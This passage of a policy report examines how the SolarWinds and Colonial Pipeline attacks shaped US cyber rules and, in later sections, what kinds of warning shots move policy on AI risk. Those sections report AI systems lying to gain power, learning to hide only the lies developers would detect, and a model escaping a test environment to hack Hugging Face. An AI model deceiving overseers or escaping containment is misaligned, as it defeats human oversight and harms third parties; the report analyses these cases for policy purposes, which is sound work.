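Most programs contain parts that other people wrote. A "software bill of materials" lists these parts, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, customers can check whether they are affected. The Commerce Department published the minimum contents of such a list in July 2021, but the budget office let each agency decide whether to ask suppliers for one. A list would probably not have exposed the Orion backdoor, because the attackers had hidden it inside one of SolarWinds' own components. It would have been more useful in December 2021, when researchers revealed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs.

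Computer logs record who logged in, from where and what they did. GAO found that agencies investigating the 2020 break-ins had limited evidence because some had preserved much less data than others. The order called for common logging rules, and in August 2021 the budget office gave agencies two years to reach its most advanced logging level. At the deadline, GAO found that 3 of 23 agencies had reached that level and 17 had not reached even the basic one.

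Agencies had 180 days to encrypt their data and adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The second check protects well against a stolen password, like the one that let the attackers into Colonial's network. It was less useful against the SolarWinds hackers, who forged credentials that bypassed it. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security firm CrowdStrike, told senators that specialists had documented the technique in 2017.

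In his written answers to the committee, *Questions for Kevin Mandia*, Mandia (2021) welcomed the order's mandatory disclosure requirements for federal contractors. The order could not impose these requirements by itself. Officials first had to rewrite the standard contract clauses, and they published a draft in October 2023.

The order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts who would investigate major incidents and publish what they learned. Senator Mark Warner had suggested something similar at the February hearing, modelled on the body that investigates plane crashes. The order asked for the SolarWinds campaign to be reviewed first, but the board began with Log4j and never published a review of SolarWinds. It later reported on a group of young extortionists called Lapsus$ and on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service. The board could not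 compel companies to give evidence.

By April 2024 agencies had completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight tasks, according to GAO. Many of these tasks involved writing guidance or setting requirements, so the figure is better evidence of the decision lag than of how many agencies had working defences. The logging results, which were poor, are a better guide to implementation.

The government has since cut back two of the measures. In January 2025 DHS dismissed the review board's members, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. In January 2026 the budget office stopped requiring agencies to get signed statements from suppliers and let each agency decide what assurances to seek.

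### Whether SolarWinds or Colonial produced the order

Most of the order's contents were planned before the Colonial attack and so were not a response to it, although President Biden signed the order five days after Colonial shut its pipeline. In February 2021, Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack* (2021) already linked to a story about possible executive orders on SolarWinds. On 26 March, six weeks before the shutdown, Reuters' *Software vendors would have to disclose breaches to U.S. government users* (2021) described a draft.

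The draft contained versions of nearly all the measures above. Edwards (2021) lists breach notices from suppliers, more digital record-keeping, multi-factor authentication, encryption, component lists for critical programs and an incident board. In Claims Journal's *Software Vendors Would Have to Disclose Breaches to U.S. Government Users* (2021), a spokeswoman for the National Security Council explained the plan by saying the SolarWinds hack showed that the government had to be able to investigate and fix threats to its services quickly.

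The Colonial shutdown may have affected the order's timing. At the end of March the order was likely to reach the president within two weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Must Report Hacks to U.S. Under Proposed Order* (2021), but he signed it about a month later than expected. The shutdown may have hurried the last steps, or officials may simply have finished. It certainly drew more attention to the order, and the White House's announcement named Colonial alongside SolarWinds and a hack of Microsoft's Exchange email software. But the order imposed no security duties on pipeline operators. Those came in the separate directive two weeks later.

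The government therefore took 150 days after FireEye's disclosure to issue the order, not five. The order came 616 days after the break-in of 4 September 2019, and for about three quarters of that time the public did not know about the attack. Even if the government had issued the order on the day of the disclosure, it would have come 15 months after the break-in.

### The reporting law, and a rule still unfinished

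FireEye had no legal duty to disclose its breach. At the hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Mandia whether the government would still be unaware of the attack if his company had not come forward. According to the Office of Senator Susan Collins' *Senator Collins Questions Technology Leaders on SolarWinds Hack*, he thought someone would probably have found the problem eventually, because there were already signs, though nobody had been able to connect them.

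Voluntary disclosure is weak because a victim that reports a breach risks lawsuits and lost customers, while much of the benefit goes to others, who can then check their own systems. Roll Call reported that by February 2021 several likely victims of the SolarWinds hackers had still not said whether they had been breached. Amazon, whose servers the attackers had used, declined to send anyone to the hearing. Warner raised the possibility of requiring companies to report breaches and protecting them from liability in return. Smith also asked for a legal duty to report, even though it would apply to Microsoft and its customers.

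Congress had considered broader duties before. Bills for a national breach-notification law failed because of industry resistance, according to Insurance Journal's *White House to Require Software Firms to Disclose Breaches to Government Customers* (2021). Warner credited Collins and Lieberman with proposing mandatory reporting for critical infrastructure in their failed 2012 bill.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on 15 March 2022, 15 months after FireEye's disclosure. It will require organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and water to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The law's contents, unlike the order's, cannot be traced to one attack. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting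 rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns after both SolarWinds and Colonial, and says that fear of cyberattacks connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent.

These duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule defining who must report and what counts as a serious incident. Congress gave the agency two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork and a better fit with other federal reporting rules.

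The final rule was due in October 2025, but before then the government moved the expected date to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). A gap in the department's funding then delayed further meetings with industry, and by July the target was September, Nextgov reported in *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

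In this report's terms, the law ended the recognition lag for incident reporting because it committed the government to a binding system. The decision lag had by then lasted more than four and a half years, longer than the period from the first SolarWinds break-in to the law's passage. Some of that time was spent on consultation, which the hurried pipeline directives had lacked, and a badly designed rule could overwhelm CISA with reports of trivial incidents. But throughout the delay, the government has continued to rely mainly on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

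Even a finished reporting rule might not have exposed the SolarWinds campaign much sooner. The Justice Department reported its suspicious server to CISA, but that did not uncover the campaign. Volexity and Palo Alto Networks had seen odd behaviour without establishing its cause, so it is unclear whether a duty to report once there is reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred would have applied to them or the think tank. Reports help shorten the delay in discovery only if someone compares them. On a new reporting form introduced in November 2026, CISA asks victims to describe what they saw in a standard vocabulary, which should make it easier to spot the same attacker in several places.

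## Which attacks change policy

The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds each led to binding rules within five months of becoming public, but most attacks do not. Federal security advice stayed voluntary after a ransomware attack on a gas pipeline that the US government reported in 2020, while the attack on Colonial a year later led to a binding rule within three weeks. Political scientists have studied for decades why some disasters change policy and similar ones do not, and writers on AI now ask which events would persuade governments to act on its dangers.

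### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book based on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He noticed that officials often ignored a problem even when statistics showed it clearly. Something else had to draw their attention to it, such as a crisis or disaster, a symbol that caught on, or a policymaker's own experience.

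Kingdon described three parallel streams in government: problems competing for attention, proposals waiting to be used, and politics, which includes the public mood and the balance between parties. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to a 1972 theory of organisations in which problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision combine unpredictably. A disaster affects the problem stream, but someone still has to connect the problem to a proposal while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called the short period when this is possible a window.

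Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure such events. A *potential* focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. By this definition, the focusing event in the SolarWinds case was FireEye's disclosure, since nobody could react to the break-in itself. Birkland explained in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that he calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell how strongly one will focus attention until its effects appear.

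*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, lists conditions that give an event more influence on policy: suddenness, severity, the way people frame the event, and the agencies and laws already in place. Suddenness helps partly because officials can present the event as bad luck and so avoid some of the blame for failing to prevent it.

The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had most of these advantages. Television showed oil-covered wildlife in the Alaskan wilderness, and the next year Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act. School shootings in the United States also get a lot of attention, but they rarely change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that because the issue is divisive, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

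The window for changing policy after an event closes quickly. Birkland describes advocates trying to attach a prepared proposal to the event while opponents try to delay action until its costs become obvious. In May 2021, TSA's emergency powers gave opponents of pipeline regulation almost no time to stall.

### Long stability and short bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory describes the same pattern over decades. Policies stay much the same for long periods, and then a few change drastically in a short time. Officials can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most policies to the specialists and interest groups who already run them. When attention to an issue rises, it is usually critical of the existing policy, and outsiders get a chance to break these insiders' control.

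Shively (2021), in *Cybersecurity policy and the Trump administration*, tested the theory on two pivotal periods in national policy. The administration's most ambitious new idea was "defending forward", or disrupting hostile hackers on foreign networks before they reached American ones. Shively found that officials moved from a nominally defensive posture to a nominally offensive one, but still fit cyber threats into their existing categories and priorities. NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyberattacks in history, happened during the same presidency.

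*A Study of Chinese Policy Attention on Cybersecurity (2022)* found a similar pattern under a very different political system, in Chinese policy texts from 1994 to 2019. Policy stagnated or changed only slightly for long periods, until major events shifted the government's attention. That shift then affected both the government's agenda and the policy tools it chose.

These studies are better at explaining the past than at predicting which attack will matter. Any long history has quiet and busy stretches, and some researchers count court rulings as well as disasters as shocks, so they can usually find an event shortly before a burst of change. The theory does help explain how the recognition lag for pipelines could last nine years and then end within three weeks of an attack. Political attention increased enormously in May 2021, although hackers had not suddenly become more capable.

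### Warning shots, near misses and expert warnings

A **warning shot** is a harmful or alarming event, well short of catastrophe, that could prompt defences in time to prevent or limit one. A focusing event may leave no time to prepare for something worse. The September 11 attacks focused attention and transformed aviation security, but they were themselves the catastrophe. Warning shots do not always attract much attention. The 2020 gas pipeline attack, for example, was a warning shot for the Colonial Pipeline attack but led to no rule changes.

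A **near miss** is an attack or plot that could have done serious damage but didn't, because of luck or a late intervention. In 1996, for example, the IRA planned to blow up electricity substations that supply London, but police arrested the team first. A near miss can serve as a warning shot if the people who could order defences hear about it. An expert warning, such as GAO's 2018 report on pipeline security, doesn't require an attack. It is an argument about what could happen, so sceptics can dispute it more easily than they can dispute a blackout.

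People often hear of near misses only if somebody has a reason to record them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance (2026)* points out that the definition of an AI incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, accepts events that nearly caused harm. A collection limited to actual damage would leave out these events, which people can learn from without anyone having been harmed.

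Some writers use "warning shot" more narrowly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses it to mean an early attempt by an AI system to gain power against its makers' wishes, while the system is still weak enough to correct. The system might lie to people or break out of a test environment, without necessarily hurting anyone. Carlsmith would prefer such events to come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time for research.

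He also warns that recognising a problem does not solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. In ordinary security, a company can likewise close the hole that an attacker used and leave others like it open.

### Eight criteria for an effective warning shot

In 2026 a group of writers who want to restrain the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

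- **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what people know today.
- **Timely:** it happens while an effective response is still possible.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
- **Sudden:** its effects arrive over a short period, so that people do not gradually get used to them.
- **Unexpected:** it contradicts what its audience believed, by enough that they cannot dismiss it as a fluke.
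- **Attributed to AI:** people blame AI for it, whether or not they are right.
- **Provoking backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development instead of eager for more.
- **Response ready:** well-placed advocates already have a worked-out policy to offer.

The writers applied the first seven criteria to several kinds of event. They thought a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help would easily count as visceral and sudden, but investigators might never establish AI's role. A cyberattack on a vital service would also be visceral, but it might surprise few people because experts have predicted such attacks for years. If these attacks became more frequent only slowly, they might never produce a shared moment of alarm. The writers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

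Whether an attack is unexpected depends on the audience. Specialists had warned for nine years that hackers were breaking into pipeline companies, but the Colonial attack still changed policy because drivers in the Southeast had never seen a cyberattack leave their filling stations without fuel. To change policy, an attack may only need to surprise voters and the politicians who answer to them.

*What Makes a Warning Shot? (2026)* suggests that the reaction to an event also depends on who announces it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee had asked for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. AI-assisted break-ins at Mexican government agencies months earlier had exposed hundreds of millions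 of records but drawn much less reaction. The article suggests that the OpenAI incident may have drawn more partly because the developer itself said it mattered, whereas lesser-known security firms had described the Mexican break-ins. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and an escaped AI is also more newsworthy than stolen tax records.

### Whether a turn to resilience counts as failure

The writers use the backlash criterion because they fear that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and doubt that any amount of ordinary preparation would help. For them, an event fails as a warning shot if governments respond by making society more resilient while AI development continues. They expect a large AI-assisted cyberattack to have this result, because people would turn to AI for defence. After a pandemic, governments would probably want AI to help prepare for the next one.

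If an AI-assisted attack leads a country to separate its utilities' networks and fund hospital backups, that is a success for someone who wants hospitals and power grids to withstand attacks, even if nobody slows AI development. Attribution to AI also matters less for this purpose, because a hospital needs working backups however the attacker wrote the ransomware. It still matters somewhat, since officials who do not know that AI made an attack easier to carry out will underestimate how many more to expect.

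Backlash can still help defenders. In the earlier example of the water utilities, a few months of restrictions on AI would shorten the time in which attackers had the tool and most plants had no defence. But if policymakers used the whole policy window to pass restrictions, the utilities would be just as vulnerable when those restrictions failed.

Policies described as "defence" also don't always harden systems against attack. Buying more AI weapons in response to an alarming demonstration may make an army stronger, but it doesn't make hospitals any safer.

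### Five comparison cases

Most of the criteria also apply to older events, with three adjustments. Any event that happened meets the likelihood criterion, "attributed to AI" becomes whether people understood the cause, and success means hardening rather than backlash. A prepared measure is also of little use unless someone can impose it or pay for it.

| Event | Who felt it | Surprise | Measure ready, with someone able to act | What followed |
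|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Universities and laboratories | High | Yes | Federal money for a response centre within weeks |
| Ukrainian grid attacks, 2015 and 2016 | Ukrainian customers, for hours at most | High, then lower | Partly | A strategy and a law in Ukraine; mostly advice in the US |
| US personnel-records breach, 2015 | Federal employees and applicants | Low among auditors | Yes | An order to agencies in eight days; a law in six months |
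| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in many countries | High | No | Sanctions and insurance exclusions |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Almost everyone | Low among experts | Partly | Emergency spending; slow reform |

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and overloaded several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Administrators had no central place to exchange information about it. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, which had funded the early internet, paid for a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Measured by spending, the recognition lag was very short, but only for responding to attacks. The worm did not lead to a general duty to build safer software, and the government prosecuted Morris under a law that Congress had passed two years earlier.

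**The Ukrainian grid attacks.** In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, the first blackout known to have been caused by hacking. A year later they briefly shut down a substation near Kyiv, but had apparently intended to do longer-lasting damage. Ukraine adopted a national cybersecurity strategy in March 2016 and a cybersecurity law in October 2017. American officials studied the first attack closely, published advice and asked for comments on isolating grid control centres from the internet. The attacks were more sophisticated than the one on Colonial and did what security specialists had feared for years, but few people outside Ukraine remember them, probably because power was restored so quickly.

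**The personnel-records breach.** In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen its files, which turned out to include background investigations covering 21.5 million people. The agency's own inspector general had criticised its security for years. Eight days after the first disclosure, the White House ordered civilian agencies to spend 30 days fixing their worst weaknesses, and the share of their users who needed more than a password to log in rose from 42 to 72 per cent. In December Congress made this extra login step compulsory for some kinds of access. Implementation was slower than the decision, and in 2021 an order from President Biden still had to give agencies a deadline for adopting the step.

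**NotPetya**, malicious software that Russian hackers spread through tampered updates, stopped ports, factories and parcel deliveries around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions in March. Insurers later rewrote their policies to exclude large attacks by states. None of these responses required software companies to protect their updates, and the SolarWinds hackers exploited the same weakness in 2020. Responsibility for the harm was divided among many countries and industries, and no single regulator could order a remedy.

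The COVID-19 pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, but it has not transformed preparations for the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it was not a classic focusing event, because it developed over weeks and months, spread everywhere and did not surprise experts. It still dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, and governments spent heavily on vaccines. But in early 2021 DeLeo and colleagues saw little sign of lessons that would apply to similar dangers. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* instead calls the pandemic a prime example of a massive focusing event, while noting the misinformation and political polarisation that came with it. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but left a difficult part on sharing dangerous pathogens for later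 talks.

In these cases, the harm an attack did does not predict how much hardening followed. NotPetya cost far more than the attack on Colonial Pipeline but did less to change American security rules. Responses were quick when an official already had a defensive measure and the means to carry it out. The Pentagon's agency had a research budget, and the White House could give orders to its own departments. TSA was in a similar position in 2021.

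COVID-19 also shows how a gradual threat can fail to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish events from indicators, such as case counts, which usually build up slowly. Indicators that climb fast enough can have much the same effect as an event, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A steady rise in AI-assisted fraud would be an indicator, and the fraud might do serious damage for years without creating an opportunity to change policy.

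### Why electricity had binding standards before pipelines

An accidental blackout did more than any attack to give the electricity industry binding cybersecurity standards. On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without electricity. Overgrown trees had touched power lines, and faulty software had kept the operators from noticing.

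Power companies already had voluntary reliability standards, and bills to make them compulsory had been before Congress for several years. In 2005 Congress made the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission responsible for the reliability of the main power system. The commission then chose an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write and enforce standards, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Smart Grid and Cybersecurity* recounts. The commission approved the first binding cybersecurity standards in January 2008, about four and a half years after the blackout and thirteen years before TSA's first pipeline directive. In 2012 a senator told a U.S. Senate hearing that the grid was the only critical infrastructure in the country with an enforceable cybersecurity standard.

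*An Improvised Patchwork* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) helps explain such differences. Atkins and Lawson interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers about why the government's security partnerships with private infrastructure owners worked better in some sectors than in others. The main predictors of success were the kind of threat that hackers posed to firms' operations and how much pressure regulators applied. Competition within an industry also mattered, as did whether the responsible agency had technical expertise, resources and a long relationship with the sector.

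Atkins and Lawson were explaining how well policies worked, not how early mandates arrived, but the same factors plausibly affect both. The energy commission had regulated power companies for decades and had an industry body ready to write technical rules, while TSA was an aviation agency whose pipeline programme had once consisted of one person. The finding that partnerships did better where regulators could apply pressure also weakens the industry's old argument that mandates would spoil a good partnership.

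In *Cooperation amidst competition*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) found considerable gaps in partnership even among banks, which have a reputation for cooperating unusually well on security. In *Integration of Effort* (2022), they give a general reason for state action, which is that the interests of infrastructure owners only partly match the government's. For example, a pipeline company loses revenue during a shutdown, but it does not compensate drivers for the time they lose queuing for petrol.

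Critics complained that the standards that followed the blackout dealt with daily operations and did not prepare the grid for a rare, coordinated attack. The system was better suited to accidents, which is unsurprising because Congress created it in response to one.

### The attacks that people forget

All these comparisons are subject to selection bias. People remember the attacks that led to new rules, partly because later accounts of the rules mention them. Anyone who studies only those attacks will conclude that large attacks usually change policy. Lists of criteria have the same bias because they tend to be based on well-known events.

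The two pipeline attacks offer a small check. Both used ransomware, and the same agency had the same legal power each time, but only the second attack produced a rule. The obvious difference is that the second caused a visible shortage. However, a new president had also taken office between the two, and the SolarWinds hack had already put cybersecurity on the agenda. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, windows for policy change tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, not after single events. Earlier attacks may therefore deserve some of the credit that Colonial gets for the rule.

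A fairer test would list attacks by size or type without looking at what followed, have someone grade each against the criteria, and only then check for new rules within a fixed period, such as the two years Birkland used in his studies. The researcher would also need to ask which rules would have come without the attack. Birkland says an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create a new policy by itself, and most of Biden's 2021 order was already in draft when Colonial shut down.

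Counting new rules also has limits. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law does not prove that anyone learned from a disaster, because many laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

### Why a warning shot may not slow a race between AI developers

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, argues that even a frightening event may leave AI developers racing. It models two rivals who are each about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *k*. With probability *p* the AI is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize worth *v*, while the loser gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both sides the same amount, *c*. The expected results are:

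First to deploy: *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *k*

Second: −(1 − *p*)*c*

Each side prefers to go first when the first amount exceeds the second. The catastrophe term appears in both amounts and cancels, so the condition becomes *v* > *k*/*p*, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 1, *p* is one half and *c* is 10. The rivals rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, although the first to deploy can expect a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 12. Between these values, each side knowingly accepts an expected loss because it expects the other to do the same. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If a warning shot convinces both sides that the loss from a catastrophe would be 20, they still rush to deploy for any prize worth more than 2, but the break-even point rises to 22, so the region grows.

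The result can be even worse if each side thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 50 per cent and its rival's at 45. Going first then seems to each side to make the world safer, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger this reason becomes. Doubling *c* from 10 to 20 now lowers the threshold at which they rush, from 1 to 0.

The argument depends on three strong assumptions: the winner takes nearly everything, the catastrophe hurts both sides equally, and, most importantly, waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe because the rival will deploy anyway. If one side's restraint could persuade the other to hold back, the right comparison would be between deploying and neither side deploying, and *c* would no longer cancel. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that models the choice before a race begins and finds that mutual restraint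 can be stable when the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that in a race already under way, each side assumes its rival will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the rivals can still make a deal and check that it is kept.

Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be. A real accident would probably also lower *p*, because developers would learn that their safety methods work less well than they thought. If *p* fell from one half to one quarter in the first example, the rivals would wait until the prize was worth 4 instead of 2. That would delay deployment somewhat, but the break-even point, with *c* at 10, would be 34.

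Tan allows that a severe enough event could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers post a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system, or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. A warning shot would then act through regulators, who need a measure ready, as TSA did. The cancellation does not apply to ordinary hardening. A power company's backups protect its own customers whatever its competitors do, so a frightening attack gives it a stronger reason to invest.

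## Why correct warnings are doubted

Industry opposition explains much of the delay over pipeline security. But part of any recognition lag comes from weak and conflicting evidence, which can lead even sensible, honest officials to doubt a correct warning.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The classic study of this difficulty is *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, which examines Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter separated signals, or evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, or evidence that pointed elsewhere. Several government agencies each held part of the evidence. Some signals got lost among indications that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. Others moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used them.

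Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, much of the noise that obscured the correct warnings was credible intelligence. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* includes the Panama Canal and the Philippines among the other plausible targets. Earlier false alarms had made America less vigilant, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blames "a poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones.

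Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officers' expectations shaped how they interpreted warnings. In late November 1941, Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that war might be close. The army's commander expected sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of approaching planes, and the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California.

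Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, explains why a sensible person might doubt a correct warning. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack this week. A report then arrives that is 20 times more likely if an attack is coming than if it is not. The officer should now put the chance at about 2 per cent, so an attack still looks very unlikely despite the strong evidence.

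The historian David Kahn disputed Wohlstetter's diagnosis in 1991, arguing that American intelligence had failed to collect the right information, since no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If Kahn is right, better sifting would have helped little. The political scientist Erik Dahl later compared successful surprise attacks with plots that the authorities had stopped. He found that general warnings were common but rarely changed anything, and that authorities prevented attacks when they had precise intelligence and leaders willing to listen.

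Dahl's finding only partly fits the pipeline case. The 2019 public warning that a cyberattack could stop a gas pipeline for days did not specify a company, date or method, so nobody could have used it to intercept the criminals who attacked Colonial. But a company can harden its systems without knowing who will attack or when. A second check on remote logins protects against many attackers, so a general warning can be reason enough to require one.

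*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* returns to Pearl Harbor and treats warning as an intelligence analyst's decision. The analyst can alert the person in charge now or wait for more signals, revising the probability of each scenario as signals arrive. Waiting reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to prepare.

### What fewer false alarms cost in time

Statisticians have studied the same choice in quality control, where an engineer watches a machine's output and has to decide when it has started to go wrong. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden showed that even the best possible rule for raising the alarm has an average delay, in the worst case, of roughly

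delay ≈ ln(*G*) / *I*

Here *G* is the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed, and ln is the natural logarithm. *I* is the average information, in nats, that each period's data provide about whether the change has happened. At 0.39 nats per month, an average month's data multiply the odds in favour of a real change by about 1.5, because *e* to the power 0.39 is about 1.5.

Suppose serious cyber incidents happen at random, once a month on average, and the rate then rises to two a month. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such events, each month yields an average of 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.39, nats of evidence that the rate has risen. An agency that tolerates one false alarm in ten years has a *G* of 120 months, so its delay is (ln 120) / 0.39, or about 12 months. If it tolerates one a year, *G* is 12 months and the delay is about 6 months.

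| Incidents rise from one a month to | Information per month | Delay at one false alarm in ten years | Delay at one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.11 nats | 44 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 0.39 nats | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 2.55 nats | 2 months | 1 month |

An agency that wants a tenth as many false alarms must therefore wait about six months longer to notice a doubling. The size of the change affects the delay even more. A fourfold rise is obvious within weeks or a couple of months, while a 50% rise can go unconfirmed for years, which is one reason slowly growing threats are easy to dispute.

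This approximation is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. For values of *G* as small as these, a month-by-month calculation gives delays closer to seven months and three months. The approximation also assumes that the agency knows the old and new rates, that the rate jumps once, and that the incidents are independent. Real incident counts break all these assumptions, since one flaw in a popular program can cause dozens of break-ins in a week. Even a seven-month delay would use up the whole window that Lee and Barry estimated for AI-assisted hacking, before anyone had chosen or installed a defence.

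An agency can also shorten the delay by improving its data. Suppose that better reports let analysts rule out half of the ordinary incidents as irrelevant. A new attack then raises the rate of the remaining incidents from 0.5 to 1.5 a month, and each month of data provides 0.65 nats of evidence. If the agency accepts one false alarm every ten years, the delay falls from 12 months to about 7. Comparing the separate reports about Orion servers in 2020 might have had a similar effect.

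How many false alarms an agency should tolerate depends on what the defences cost and whether it can reverse them. Officials also fear that false alarms will damage their credibility, but people may be more forgiving than officials expect. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that approached the south-eastern United States in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions. However, people can watch a hurricane turn away on a weather map, while a company that spends heavily to stop an attack that never comes has no such evidence that the danger was real.

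### The sceptics' case

Some people who give warnings gain from being believed. Political scientists call it "threat inflation" when elites try to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. In 2011 Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, applied the idea to cybersecurity. They compared cybersecurity rhetoric with the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, because officials in both cases asked the public to trust evidence it could not see. They also pointed out that contractors and government agencies stood to gain money and power from the alarm.

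People have predicted an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since at least 1991. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, urged Congress to pass the Lieberman-Collins bill and warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains, contaminate a city's water or shut down the power grid across much of the country. No attack on the United States has since come close to what he described. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, argued that people would also cope better than such scenarios suggest. He pointed to past blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, which societies usually handled better than planners had feared.

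The sceptics were right about the most dramatic predictions, but a warning can exaggerate the worst case and still be right that defences are too weak. Hackers were inside the networks of gas pipeline companies when Panetta spoke, and NotPetya later did enormous damage without causing anything like a second Pearl Harbor. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that the danger was small, that defences worked or that capable states held back for their own reasons.

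The sceptics' main remedy, publishing the evidence, would also have helped the people giving the warnings. Federal agencies did not disclose the full extent of the pipeline intrusions for nine years, so a senator who doubted the threat in 2012 could not have checked how many operators the hackers had targeted. Secrecy weakened a true warning, much as it had in 1941, and presenting a lurid scenario did little to make up for the missing facts.

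A similar argument broke out over AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue text in a convincing style. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing fears that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and released a much smaller version. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that the decision kept researchers from studying the model. In August, two graduate students from Brown University released a model of the same size that they had trained. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

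OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the model an experiment in responsible release, and the nine-month delay did society little harm. The misuse OpenAI feared arrived later, with better models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminals now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, though nobody has systematic data on how common this is. So OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but several years early, and wrong about the model it withheld. People who hear a warning and then see nothing happen cannot tell whether it was early or false, so a developer that warns at the first plausible moment may make its next warning harder to believe.

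### How near misses can reassure people

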